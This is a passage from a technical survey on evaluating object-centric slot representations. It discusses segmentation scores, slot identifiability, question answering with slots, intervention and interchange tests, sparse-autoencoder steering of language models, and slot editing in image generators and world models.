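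*Dual-State Slot Attention* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison with simulated masks. A prediction that captured the foreground well but broke up the background scored 0.958 on FG-ARI and 0.770 on mBO, compared with 0.718 and 0.591 for the paper's own model. The paper also reports an FG-ARI of 1.000 for a single slot that covers the whole image. Under the standard formula, that slot scores 0 if the image contains two or more objects. With only one object, the formula gives 0/0, which software usually sets to 1. But in that case a prediction that splits the object should score 0, and the paper reports 0.455 for one. The perfect score probably comes from the software used rather than the definition of FG-ARI.

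Real models also get conflicting scores. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) compares published models on MOVi-C, a set of rendered scenes with 3 to 10 scanned objects. DINOSAUR and SlotDiffusion, a slot model with a diffusion decoder, have almost the same FG-ARI (67.0 and 66.9) but very different mBO (34.5 and 43.6). Reporting only FG-ARI would hide how much looser DINOSAUR's masks are.

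### Why an exact mask does not fix a slot's contents

Brady and colleagues' results suggest that slots can store information about other objects in spare parts of their code that the decoder ignores. In the extreme case, if each slot of a perfect model also held a copy of another slot's numbers, every segmentation score would stay the same. The slot identifiability score would fall from about 1 to about 0, because it subtracts the information a slot contains about other objects.

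Training on pretrained features can produce a milder version of this. In slot attention, the input to slot $j$ is a weighted average over patches,

$$u_j = \sum_i w_{ij}\, v\big(h_i(x)\big), \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\text{attn}_{ij}}{\sum_l \text{attn}_{lj}},$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the backbone's feature for patch $i$ of image $x$, and $v$ is a learned linear map. A mask shows which weights $w_{ij}$ are large. Even if every weight outside the cup were zero, $u_j$ could still depend on the plate, because each patch feature can depend on the whole image. DINOSAUR's loss even encourages the slot to keep information about the plate, since the decoder has to rebuild those features.

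The weights outside the mask are usually not zero either. Software typically draws a mask by assigning each patch to the slot with the largest share of it, but each slot receives input from every patch. Suppose a slot has a 0.9 share of each of the cup's 10 patches and a 0.05 share of each of the other 186. Its mask matches the cup exactly, but the cup contributes $10 \times 0.9 = 9$ to the slot's total weight and the other patches contribute $186 \times 0.05 = 9.3$, so slightly more than half of the slot's input comes from outside its mask.

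Tran and colleagues identify this division by the total weight as a cause of lost objects in video. When an object disappears behind another, its slot has only weak shares, and the division scales them up. Their fix is to multiply each weight by the square root of the original share, which would reduce the outside contribution in the cup example from 51% to 20%. In a test of this change alone on MOVi-C videos, ARI over all pixels rose from 53.3 to 71.2 but FG-ARI fell from 65.5 to 57.6, so an evaluator who looked only at FG-ARI would have rejected the change.

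An object hidden in a frame has no visible mask there, so that frame's segmentation scores can't show whether the object's slot still contains its position. In *TSA*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026) describe a kayaker who disappears behind a capsized kayak. The kayaker's slot moves to the hull, overwriting its description of the kayaker, and a different slot picks up the kayaker afterwards. Their remedy lets a slot keep its old state and stay out of decoding while its object is hidden.

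In one of their tests on videos with heavy occlusion, adding the decoding part of this remedy barely changed FG-ARI (61.5 before, 61.1 after), but HOTA, a tracking score that combines finding objects with keeping their identities, rose from 21.2 to 39.4. These results come from one training run. mBO also rose, from 23.3 to 34.4, so tighter masks may explain part of the HOTA gain.

Another model, RandSF.Q, scores 82.1 on FG-ARI on the crowded MOVi-E videos but only 14.9 on IDF1, which measures how consistently predicted tracks follow the same objects. IDF1 usually counts a predicted mask only if it overlaps the object by at least half. RandSF.Q's mBO is 23.0, so its low IDF1 probably reflects loose masks as well as confused identities.

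A model given perfect masks would make no segmentation errors, but its object codes could still be wrong. *EditCLEVR* (Karnam and Sathish, 2026) compares pairs of rendered scenes that differ in one property of one object, so only that object's code should change. Its baseline results indicate that models can perform worse on unfamiliar combinations of properties even when they receive the true masks.

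Slots with poor masks can also have good contents. In the halved image, each slot could contain its object's exact position and colour and nothing about the other object. The mBO would be 0.10, but the slot identifiability score could be perfect.

### The evidence that segmentation is a useful proxy

Masks don't determine contents, but the two might still improve together in practice. The best evidence for this comes from Dittadi, Papa and colleagues (2022), in *Generalization and Robustness Implications in Object-Centric Learning*. They trained four kinds of slot model on five sets of synthetic images, with ten random seeds for each combination, which gave 200 models. They froze each model's slots and trained probes on 10,000 images to predict object properties such as colour, size and position, then tested the probes on 2,000 other images.

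ARI had a strong rank correlation with probe performance for every data set and property, generally stronger than that of reconstruction error. Dittadi and colleagues also cite follow-up work in which ARI remained a good predictor when objects had complex textures, while reconstruction error did not. They recommend ARI for choosing between models when true masks are available.

Poor segmentation plausibly causes poor property prediction. If one slot covers two objects, a probe that predicts one set of properties per slot has to get at least one object wrong. Models that fail to separate objects should therefore do badly on both measures, and a study with many seeds and designs will include some of these failures. The correlation between the two measures is weaker evidence about models that all separate objects fairly well.

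The result also depends on the segmentation score. Besides ARI, Dittadi and colleagues tested two versions of segmentation covering, one that weights objects by size and one that weights them equally. The equally weighted version averages each object's best overlap, as mBO does. Neither version was consistently related to probe performance across the data sets. The study therefore supports ARI as a proxy, but not the overlap scores that many recent papers emphasise.

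Predicting an object's properties from its slot also tests only part of slot identifiability, because it doesn't check whether the slot contains information about other objects. The study used models trained on pixels, and the properties in its images were independent within and between objects. A readout on a pretrained backbone, applied to photographs where certain objects tend to appear together, is a much harder case.

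In another experiment from the same study, the researchers changed one object in each test image, for instance by giving it a new colour or shape. This usually had little effect on segmentation, but probes often predicted the changed object's other properties much less accurately. Retraining the probes on the changed images did not help much, which suggests that the slots themselves had become less accurate. Predictions for unchanged objects were mostly unaffected.

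### Better masks without slots

If good segmentation were enough, a segmentation model would solve the problem without any slots. Rubinstein and colleagues compared slot models with two such models, High-Quality Entity Segmentation (HQES) and Segment Anything (SAM):

| Model | MOVi-C FG-ARI | MOVi-C mBO | MOVi-E FG-ARI | MOVi-E mBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOSAUR | 67.0 | 34.5 | 71.1 | 24.2 |
| FT-DINOSAUR | 73.3 | 44.2 | 71.1 | 29.9 |
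| HQES | 79.3 | 65.4 | 87.2 | 63.8 |
| SAM | 79.7 | 73.5 | 84.7 | 69.7 |

FT-DINOSAUR is a version of DINOSAUR with a fine-tuned backbone. HQES and SAM score highest by a wide margin, especially on mBO, but unlike the slot models, they were trained on example masks. They output only masks, with no code for an object's colour or position. Ranking models by segmentation score would therefore put these two first, even though they are not designed to describe objects.

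Rubinstein and colleagues obtain descriptions by encoding each object separately. Their method, OCCAM, replaces everything outside an object's mask with grey, crops the image to the object, enlarges the crop to full size and passes it to an ordinary image encoder. OCCAM then picks the crop most likely to show the main object and classifies it.

Greying out the rest of the image before encoding stops the backbone from mixing in the neighbours' pixels. Slot attention on whole-image features cannot prevent this mixing. The outline can still reveal something about a neighbour, for example when a plate hides part of a cup. Cropping and enlarging discard the object's position and its size in the image, so an evaluator who wants those variables must get them from the mask. A variant of OCCAM keeps the full image and supplies the mask as an extra channel, which lets information from the neighbours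 back in.

On ImageNet-D, a set of images with misleading backgrounds, this procedure classified 78.5% correctly with HQES masks and 71.5% with FT-DINOSAUR masks. LLaVA 1.5, a vision-language model, reached 73.3%. The gap between the two sets of masks shows that better masks help when a separate encoder describes each object. Because the procedure did not use FT-DINOSAUR's slot vectors, the result is not evidence about what the slots contain.

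One of OCCAM's two selection rules picks the crop for which the classifier gives the true label the highest probability. Rubinstein and colleagues use this rule only to diagnose errors, since a real user would not know the label. The rule also favours methods that produce more masks, because each extra crop is another chance to match the label.

### Slots as input to a language model

Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026) provide more recent evidence against the proxy in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*. They gave the slots to a language model and tested how well it answered questions about images. They first trained a small network to convert each slot into the language model's input format, then trained this network and the language model together on 665,000 instruction examples, most of them about images. The trained system could then take many question-answering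 tests without further training. They repeated this for each slot model with two language models, Phi-2 and the larger Qwen2-7B.

FT-DINOSAUR had the best masks, with an mIoU of 34.52 on the COCO photographs, compared with 27.25 for DINOSAURv2, which uses a frozen DINOv2 backbone. But Phi-2 answered fewer VQAv2 test questions correctly with FT-DINOSAUR's slots (60.97%) than with DINOSAURv2's (63.84%). Phi-2 scored 44.71% when it received random noise instead of an image and 71.15% when it received 196 DINOv2 patch features. Compared with noise, DINOSAURv2's seven slots therefore provided 72% of the improvement that the patch features gave, and FT-DINOSAUR's provided 61%.

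With Qwen2-7B, though, the two slot models scored almost the same, 66.23% for DINOSAURv2 and 66.09% for FT-DINOSAUR. Much of the difference therefore seems to depend on how well a particular language model can use the slots. The ranking also varied with the type of question. With a single language model, FT-DINOSAUR did best of six slot models on GQA questions about whether an object was present (79.95%), but it trailed DINOSAURv2 by 0.8 to 2.1 points on questions about attributes, categories and relations.

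Singh and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.2 between mIoU and VQAv2 accuracy across only four models. If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation of −0.2 or lower would occur 46% of the time. Without FT-DINOSAUR, the correlation is 1, because the other three models rank in the same order on both measures.

FT-DINOSAUR also differs from the other three models in that its backbone was fine-tuned and theirs were frozen. Singh and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on a relatively small data set may have made the features less general. If so, the weaker answers came from the changed features rather than from the better masks.

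In the same paper, replacing DINOSAUR's original DINO backbone with DINOv2 lowered mIoU from 50.5 to 48.0 on a set of GQA questions with object masks, but raised accuracy with Phi-2 from 60.1% to 66.3%. The slot design stayed the same, so the better answers probably came from the better backbone.

The researchers also added decoders to StableLSD, a slot model that reconstructs images, while its DINOv2 backbone stayed frozen:

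| What the slots must reconstruct | mIoU | VQAv2 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The image | 47.94 | 62.06% |
| The image and DINOv2 features | 55.76 | 61.40% |
| The image, DINOv2 features and a summary of edges | 56.92 | 65.58% |

The step that most improved the masks slightly lowered VQAv2 accuracy, though it raised accuracy on the three other question tests that the researchers report for this comparison. The step that barely changed the masks raised VQAv2 accuracy by more than 4 points. The researchers did not retrain the language models with different random seeds, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Even so, the results make it doubtful that mIoU can rank good slot models by usefulness.

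These findings do not directly contradict those of Dittadi and colleagues. Singh and colleagues used mIoU and mBO, which are similar to the covering scores that Dittadi and colleagues also found inconsistent. Singh and colleagues also compared a few successful models on photographs, while Dittadi and colleagues compared many runs on simple synthetic scenes. ARI may still help identify runs that failed to separate objects.

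### Scoring the answer and the mask together

A model can answer a question correctly without a good mask for the relevant object, or by using a slot that covers something else. Grounded accuracy (G-Acc), which Singh and colleagues take from earlier work on the GQA data set, deals with the poor mask:

$$\text{G-Acc} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)\;\text{IoU}(P_i, G_i).$$

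For question $i$, $G_i$ is the true mask of the objects needed to answer it, and $P_i$ is the model's predicted mask. The indicator $\mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise, so a correct answer gets credit in proportion to the overlap between the two masks.

G-Acc does not check which slots influenced the answer. Attribution-aware grounded accuracy (AwGA) does:

$$\text{AwGA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}(\hat{y}_i = y_i)\;\text{IoU}\big(P_i^{\text{top}}, G_i\big).$$

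To find $P_i^{\text{top}}$, the evaluator computes the gradient of the output with respect to each slot, which measures how much a small change in that slot would affect the answer. The evaluator then combines the masks of the $K$ slots with the largest gradients, where $K$ is the number of objects needed to answer the question.

Suppose a model correctly answers two questions about a cup, and the cup slot's mask overlaps the cup by 0.8. The cup slot has the largest gradient for one question, and the plate slot does for the other. Accuracy is 1, G-Acc is 0.8 and AwGA is 0.4. The lower AwGA could mean that the plate slot also describes the cup, which no segmentation score can detect.

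The test set has 10,000 GQA questions. Singh and colleagues used the segmentation model SAM 2 to turn GQA's object boxes into masks. They excluded images with more than seven boxes or with boxes covering less than 10% of the image. These filters make the task easier, and DINOSAURv2's mIoU is 47.99 on this set, compared with 27.25 on COCO.

Singh and colleagues report rank correlations between accuracy and mIoU of 0.35 for Phi-2 and 0.50 for Qwen2-7B. The scores they print for the eight slot models give different values. With Phi-2, the squared differences between each model's two ranks sum to 106, so

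$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 106}{8\,(8^2 - 1)} \approx -0.26.$$

The same calculation for the other pairs gives:

| Pair of scores | Phi-2 | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and mIoU | −0.26 | −0.29 |
| AwGA and mIoU | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| AwGA and accuracy | 0.17 | −0.04 |

With only eight models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.74 in size to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Neither the reported nor the recalculated correlations between accuracy and mIoU meet this threshold, so the conclusion that one is a poor guide to the other still holds. The recalculation is a bigger problem for AwGA, which is meant to combine answers with masks but ranks these models almost exactly as mIoU does and has little relationship with accuracy. One reason may be that the best mIoU is 23% higher than the worst, while the best accuracy with Phi-2 is only 12% higher than the worst, so differences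 in masks have more influence on the product.

AwGA is also low for every model. Dividing G-Acc by accuracy gives the average overlap on correctly answered questions, which is 0.49 to 0.60 with Phi-2, but the same calculation for AwGA gives only 0.18 to 0.22. Either the language model often gets its answers from slots that do not cover the relevant objects, or the gradients often identify the wrong slots. Using integrated gradients, another way of attributing an answer to slots, reduced AwGA by about a third for most models, although their ranking remained similar. Absolute values therefore mean little without a baseline, which an evaluator could get by choosing $K$ slots at random for each question and recomputing the score.

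### Why useful slots may still not be identifiable

Question answering measures whether a language model can use the slots, which is closer than segmentation to what many users want. But it does not show that the slots have recovered separate variables, because the language model and the network that feeds it form a powerful probe that may separate the variables itself. In the VQAv2 results, the raw DINOv2 patches scored higher than every slot model, although no patch is meant to describe a whole object.

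That comparison favours the patches in one respect, because the language model received 196 of them and only seven slots. *Are Object-Centric Representations Better at Compositional Generalization?* (2026) compares backbones with and without slots, accounting for representation size, training data and computing budget. The versions with slots did better on harder questions about unfamiliar combinations of properties. The original backbone features did better only in easier settings and usually needed more computation. These results are a good reason to use slots, but they are not evidence of identifiability.

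Some questions hardly test the image representation. On yes-or-no questions about hypothetical changes to a scene, Phi-2 scored 71.4% with random noise in place of the image and 63.7% with DINOv2 features. Singh and colleagues suggest that language patterns alone are often enough to answer such questions. An evaluator should therefore always include a version of the system without access to the image.

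Researchers could test whether segmentation scores predict identifiability by training many slot models on the same frozen backbone and evaluating them on rendered scenes with independently sampled objects. They could then compare each model's FG-ARI and mBO with its slot identifiability score, first across all runs and then among only the runs that separated the objects well. A strong correlation among the runs that separated objects well would justify using segmentation scores to choose between good models. If the correlation appears only across all runs, the scores would be useful only for discarding failures.

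## Editing a recovered variable and checking what follows

A slot can match its object, and its codes can predict the object's position, even if the rest of the model doesn't use them. To find out whether the model uses a variable, an evaluator has to edit it and see how the output changes.

### The procedure

An intervention test has five steps:

1. Choose a variable and the code or slot that is meant to hold it.
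2. Run the model on an input and record the output.
3. Give the code a new value, leave everything else as it was, and run the rest of the model again.
4. Subtract the first output from the second to get the effect of the edit.
5. Work out how the same change in the world would have changed the outcome, and compare the two effects.

The last step usually needs a simulator, which can restart a scene from a stored state with one thing changed. In *FORCE*, Sood and Lee (2026) run both the model and the simulator twice, with and without the edit. The difference between the model's two results is the predicted effect, and the difference between the simulator's two is the true effect.

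Comparing only the edited outcomes can make a model that ignores an edit look better than one that responds correctly. Suppose a ball will land at 5.0 metres, a model predicts 5.5, and a small push should move the landing point to 5.2. If the model predicts 5.7 after the edit, it has the effect of the push exactly right, but its prediction is off by 0.5. A model that ignored the edit would still predict 5.5 and be off by only 0.3. This problem is realistic because, for three of the four kinds of edit that Sood and Lee tested, the model's ordinary prediction error was 4 to 11 times as large as the true effect.

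Editing one variable should sometimes change others. In the electrical circuit from earlier, raising the temperature should also raise the resistance, so a model in which resistance stayed the same would be wrong.

As Joshi and colleagues explain in *Position*, a successful edit shows only that intervening at this point in the model changes the output under the tested conditions. It does not show that the model represents the variable nowhere else, or that the edit will work on new kinds of input.

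### Choosing the edit and where to measure it

The new value can be a constant or a value copied from another input. A constant is easy to describe, but the model may never produce it on real data, and the later layers' response to it may not reflect their normal behaviour. The model does produce the copied value, but it may never produce it together with the other codes.

A very large edit can take the model outside the range it was trained on, while the effect of a very small one can be hard to distinguish from prediction error. An evaluator should therefore test several sizes, mostly within the range the code covers on real inputs, and report the results for each.

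The evaluator should measure the edit's effect on an output from a later stage of the model, such as the decoded image, the predicted motion or the final answer. In a model that predicts video, the evaluator also has to check that the edit lasts, because a model that recomputes the variable at every step may overwrite the new value. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) avoids one cause of overwriting by changing an object's velocity in the model's hidden state and then running the model without further observations.

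Finally, the evaluator has to separate the edit's effect from reconstruction error. Many readouts turn activations $h$ into codes $F(h)$, and a decoder $G$ turns the codes back into activations. Some information gets lost on the way, so passing the activations through the readout can change the model's output even without an edit. Mueller and colleagues correct for this by adding the lost part back:

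$$\tilde{h} = G\big(F(h)\text{ with code } i \text{ set to } v\big) + \big(h - G(F(h))\big).$$

If code $i$ keeps its old value, $\tilde{h}$ equals $h$ exactly, so any change in the output comes from the edit. This mattered in their experiments because one of their autoencoders preserved only about 78% of the variance in the activations. However, if the readout missed part of the concept, the added term restores that part at its old value, which may weaken the edit.

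### Swapping slots between images

An evaluator can describe what a network is supposed to compute as a small causal model with variables a person understands, then test whether the network behaves like it. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger et al., 2023) develops the theory. The small model is a causal abstraction of the network if matching interventions on both always lead to matching results.

The usual test is an interchange intervention. The evaluator runs the network on a "base" input but sets one part of the network to the value it takes on a "source" input. The evaluator then makes the same change in the small causal model and checks whether the two outputs agree.

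Suppose a hybrid model answers whether a cup is to the left of a plate. The small causal model has one variable for the cup's position and one for the plate's, and answers "yes" if the cup's is smaller:

| | Cup's position | Plate's position | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base image | 2 | 5 | Yes |
| Source image | 8 | 9 | Yes |
| Base image with the source's cup | 8 | 5 | No |

The evaluator matches the slots to the objects in both images, replaces the base image's cup slot with the source image's, and runs the part of the model that gives the answer. If the cup slot holds the cup's position and the model uses it, the answer should change to "no". If the answer stays "yes", the model may not be using the slot, or the source's cup slot may also contain the plate's position, 9, and the model may be using that.

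Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the small causal model give the same output. It needs a baseline, because many swaps do not change the correct answer. If 80% of the swaps leave the answer unchanged, a network that answers every base question correctly but ignores the cup slot scores 0.80. Reporting the accuracy separately for swaps that should change the answer avoids this problem.

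Swapping the whole slot also moves the cup's colour and size. Changing one number inside the slot might avoid this, but that number need not have a stable meaning, because a slot can satisfy the definition of slot identifiability while mixing the object's properties. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, prove a related result for groups of codes called blocks, which include slots. If a causal abstraction assigns one concept to each block, any invertible change within the blocks preserves the abstraction, provided the evaluator updates the mapping from blocks to concepts, but mixing different blocks can break it. Editing a complete block is therefore safer than editing a single number inside it.

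To change one property inside a block, Zaghw and colleagues fit a linear map (plus a constant) that predicts the property from the block. They then choose the block value closest to the current one for which the map predicts the desired property. Whether this leaves the other properties alone depends on how the block stores them. Take a disc with position $p = 2$ and brightness $b = 1$, and suppose the target position is 4:

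- If the block holds $(p+b,\; p-b) = (3, 1)$, the closest suitable value is $(5, 3)$. It corresponds to a position of 4 and a brightness of 1, as intended.
- If the block holds $(p,\; p+b) = (2, 3)$, the closest suitable value is $(4, 3)$. The position is again 4, but the brightness has fallen to −1.

The evaluator therefore also has to check the properties that were not edited. Zaghw and colleagues did this on synthetic data by comparing each edited output with the exact data that the changed factor would have produced. In their reference model, the normalised error was 0.0073 for ordinary reconstruction and 0.0074 after an edit, so editing added almost no error. They also transferred the edits to four separately trained models, where the error was between 0.009 and 0.012.

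This was a favourable case. The models' structure matched the process that generated the data, and the researchers excluded six of the ten additional models because they reconstructed the data poorly.

### Steering concepts in a language model

Mueller and colleagues tested whether good scores on labelled concepts predict good edits. They used a grammar to generate about 382,000 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, each labelled for four concepts:

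- voice (active or passive)
- tense (present or past)
- sentiment (positive, neutral or negative)
- domain (news, science, fantasy or other)

They could also control how often certain values, such as science and positive sentiment, occurred together in training.

The researchers trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on two frozen language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, with linear probes as a supervised comparison. The probes had the highest mean correlation coefficient (MCC) until the correlation between concepts reached about 0.9. Because the autoencoders had scored high on disentanglement, the researchers expected each feature to affect only its own concept.

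For each concept value, such as "past tense", they took the autoencoder feature whose activation correlated most strongly with it. They then steered the language model by setting this feature to five times its highest activation in the training data. Other probes, trained on the model's final layer, measured how much the log-odds of each concept value changed.

The results form an effect matrix $S$, where $S_{ij}$ is the change in value $j$ after steering the feature for value $i$. Two ratios summarise it:

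$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_{j} |S_{ij}|}, \qquad \text{independence}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_{j} |S_{ji}|}.$$

Both sums leave out every value of the concept that $i$ belongs to, because making a sentence more positive should also make it less negative. Selectivity is high if a feature affects little besides its target, and independence is high if other features have little effect on that target. Both can exceed 1.

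Here is a small invented example with one value from each of three concepts:

| Feature steered | Change in past tense | Change in positive sentiment | Change in science | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Positive sentiment | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Science | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0.8 |
| **Independence** | 1.6 | 1.0 | 2.7 | |

The feature for positive sentiment is the most selective, so it is safe to use for changing only the sentiment. However, other features disturb positive sentiment more easily than any other target, and the science feature is unsuitable for changing the domain while keeping the sentiment fixed.

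The ratios also ignore the sign of the effect. A feature that made sentences less positive when it should have made them more positive could still have high selectivity, so researchers should publish the matrix too. In the experiment, steering generally moved the target in the right direction.

The table below gives Mueller and colleagues' averages, with the highest single value in brackets. The correlation is between science and positive sentiment in the autoencoder's training data.

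| Autoencoder | Correlation | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
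| Sparse shift | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Sparse shift | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

The ReLU design uses a penalty to encourage small activations, while Top-K keeps only the strongest features for each input. The sparse shift design learns from differences between pairs of sentences. No design was consistently selective. Training on more strongly correlated concepts lowered some scores but raised others.

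A selectivity of 0.29 means that the side effects add up to $1/0.29 \approx 3.4$ times the effect on the target, but this total covers many concept values. The four concepts have eleven values between them, so the sum has seven terms when the target is a domain, eight when it is a sentiment, and nine when it is a voice or tense. The average side effect per value is therefore about 0.4 to 0.5 times the target effect. At a selectivity of 0.84, the best average in the table, it is 0.13 to 0.17 times the target effect.

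A feature that moved every value equally would have a selectivity between 0.11 and 0.14, so a feature at 0.29 favours its target, but not enough for precise control. This range depends on how many values a study tests. Testing more concepts can only lower selectivity, so scores from studies with different lists of concepts are not comparable.

The ReLU autoencoders are also a weak example of sparse features, because almost half of their features were active at once. But low sparsity doesn't explain all the side effects, because on Pythia the sparse shift autoencoder had the same average selectivity of 0.29 at the lower correlation, even though about 99% of its features were zero.

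### Why additive effects do not imply selectivity

Mueller and colleagues also tested whether features interact. They steered two features separately, added the effects on a concept, and compared the sum with the effect of steering both at once. They call the features disjoint if the two agree:

$$\Delta_i(\text{both}) = \Delta_i(\text{feature } i) + \Delta_i(\text{feature } j).$$

The predicted and actual effects agreed almost perfectly, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00. Combined edits are therefore predictable, but not necessarily selective. In the invented matrix, suppose the effects of steering past tense and science add up exactly. Steering both then raises positive sentiment by $1 + 3 = 4$, as much as steering sentiment's own feature does. R² would be 1 even though neither feature is related to sentiment.

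For the sparse shift autoencoders, additivity may even follow from the setup. The researchers trained them on the final layer, which the linear probes also read. If they also made the edits there, each edit added a fixed vector to the activations, and two edits together always change a linear probe's output by the sum of their separate effects. The result is more informative for the other designs, because their edits passed through several more layers before reaching the probes.

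### How far to trust the steering results

An edit of five times the maximum activation is far outside the normal range, and its size alone could cause side effects. Both language models rescale their activations before each layer. Suppose the activations have length 10 and the edit adds a vector of length 50 at a right angle to them. The total length is about 51, so rescaling shrinks the original activations to about a fifth of their usual size. Probes for other concepts could then give different readings even if the edited feature is unrelated to those concepts.

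The researchers tested additivity at edit sizes from 0.1 to 5, but the selectivity table uses only 5. Measuring selectivity at the smaller sizes would show how much of the problem comes from edit size. Steering randomly chosen features by the same amount would be another useful control.

The side effects could also come from the probes. On test sentences, each probe was accurate for its own concept and no better than chance for unrelated ones, so Mueller and colleagues think the features are the more likely source. But they checked the probes on ordinary activations, and a probe that is accurate on those can still misclassify edited activations that no sentence would produce. A stronger test would have the language model generate text after each edit, then have people or an independent classifier label that text for all four concepts.

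The choice of feature could also affect the results, because the feature that best detects a concept in the input may not be the one that controls it in the output. When Mueller and colleagues instead picked features by their estimated influence on a probe, the effects were larger, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower. The experiment is good evidence that high disentanglement does not guarantee selective edits, but the side effects may differ in size for smaller edits.

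### Changing the factors instead of the codes

Steering changes a code and measures the output, whereas the interventional robustness score (IRS) changes the true factors and measures the code. *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* (Suter, Miladinović and colleagues, 2018) introduced IRS to test whether a code meant to track one factor stays the same when other factors change.

The score builds on post-interventional disagreement. In the disc example, the code $c_2 = 0.8\,z_2 + 0.6\,z_3$ is meant to track position $z_2$ but also depends on brightness $z_3$. If the evaluator sets the position to 1 and lets the brightness vary around its mean of 0, the code averages 0.8. If the evaluator also sets the brightness to 2, the average becomes 2.0. The disagreement is the distance between these averages, 1.2. It would be 0 for a code that depended only on position.

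IRS turns such disagreements into a score from 0 to 1. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) interprets a score of 1 to mean that a code changes when its own factor changes but not when any other does. The evaluator should separately check that the code changes with its own factor, because a code that never changes also has a disagreement of 0.

Suter and colleagues show how to estimate IRS from existing labelled data, without new interventions. Their method allows factors to be correlated through a common cause, but it assumes that no factor causes another. The circuit violates this assumption because temperature affects resistance.

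T-MEX, one of the scores Joshi and colleagues tested, addresses a similar question without any intervention. The evaluator first states which factors each code should measure, then runs a statistical test for every code and factor to check whether the two are still related once all the other factors are known. T-MEX is the number of test results that contradict what the evaluator stated, so lower is better. For the disc, code 2 should measure only position, but it also varies with brightness among discs at the same position, which adds 1 to the score.

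*The third pillar of causal analysis?* compares T-MEX with R² in a simulation where one code should measure only the first of three related variables:

| Model | T-MEX | R² for the intended variable | R² for the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well trained | 0.12 | 0.998 | 0.75 and 0.80 |
| Poorly trained | 1.18 | 0.67 | 0.83 and 0.87 |
| Well trained, then deliberately mixed | 2.00 | 0.94 | 0.54 and 0.66 |

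The well-trained model's score is close to 0.1, the number of false alarms expected from two tests at the 5% level. The deliberately mixed code failed both tests every time, even though its R² for the intended variable was 0.94.

The researchers then used each code to control for the first variable while estimating how one observed quantity affects another. The error in this estimate followed T-MEX much more closely than it followed R². But T-MEX counts only whether a relationship is detectable, not how strong it is, so with enough data, a trace of brightness in a position code would add as much to the score as an equal mixture of the two.

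Neither IRS nor T-MEX shows whether the model uses the code, so an evaluator still has to edit the code to make claims about control.

### Editing slots in image generators

Slots can control a large pretrained image generator. *Slot-Guided Adaptation of Pre-trained Diffusion Models for Object-Centric Learning and Compositional Generation* (2025) introduces SlotAdapt, which passes slots to Stable Diffusion through small added layers. According to *Compositional Video Synthesis by Temporal Object-Centric Learning* (2025), which extends the method to video, training changes only those layers and the slot attention module.

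Chatzisavvas and colleagues describe a typical set of edits for another such model, SlotDiffusion. To remove an object, they find the slots whose masks overlap it and generate the image without them. To insert one, they add its slots from another image. They can also combine the objects from one image with the background from another. For the background, they use the slot with the largest mask and several slots with very small masks. They include the slots with small masks because these also affected how the background looked, which means a slot can influence the image more than the size of its mask suggests.

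SlotAdapt produced the first successful edits of this kind on COCO's everyday photographs, but acknowledges that the rest of the image may change slightly. Some of that change is reconstruction error. To isolate the edit's effect, an evaluator should generate an unedited reconstruction from the same random noise and measure how the edited image differs from it inside and outside the object's area.

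A realistic edited image is weak evidence that the slots hold the right variables, because a generator trained on millions of pictures can convincingly fill the space behind a removed cup even if the slots contain nothing about that space. Photographs also provide no correct edited image to compare with the model's. In rendered scenes, the evaluator can delete the cup from the scene file, render the scene again, and compare the new render with the model's image.

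### Editing relations in a world model

Sood and Lee had a true answer for every edit because their videos came from a simulator. Four objects move in a box, and two springs each connect a pair of them. Slot attention on frozen DINOv2 features finds the objects. From 16 frames of motion, the model then infers two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, for every pair. The force between two objects at distance $d$ is

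$$\text{force} = \alpha d - \beta.$$

The force is zero when $d = \beta/\alpha$, the spring's resting length. If $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, this length is 0.5, and raising $\beta$ to 1.2 increases it to 0.6. The researchers tested four edits: removing a spring, changing its resting length, giving it another spring's resting length, and adding a spring between unconnected objects.

The score is the average cosine between the predicted and true changes in each object's position after ten steps. A score of 1 means every object moved in exactly the right direction, and the score is near 0 if the directions are unrelated. It does not measure whether the objects moved by the right amount.

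| Edit | Score from video | Direction guessed without a model | Editing the wrong pair | Recomputing the relation at each step | Score from exact positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Change length | 0.37 | 0.29 | −0.05 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| Transfer length | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Introduce | 0.32 | 0.00 | −0.03 | 0.23 | 0.85 |

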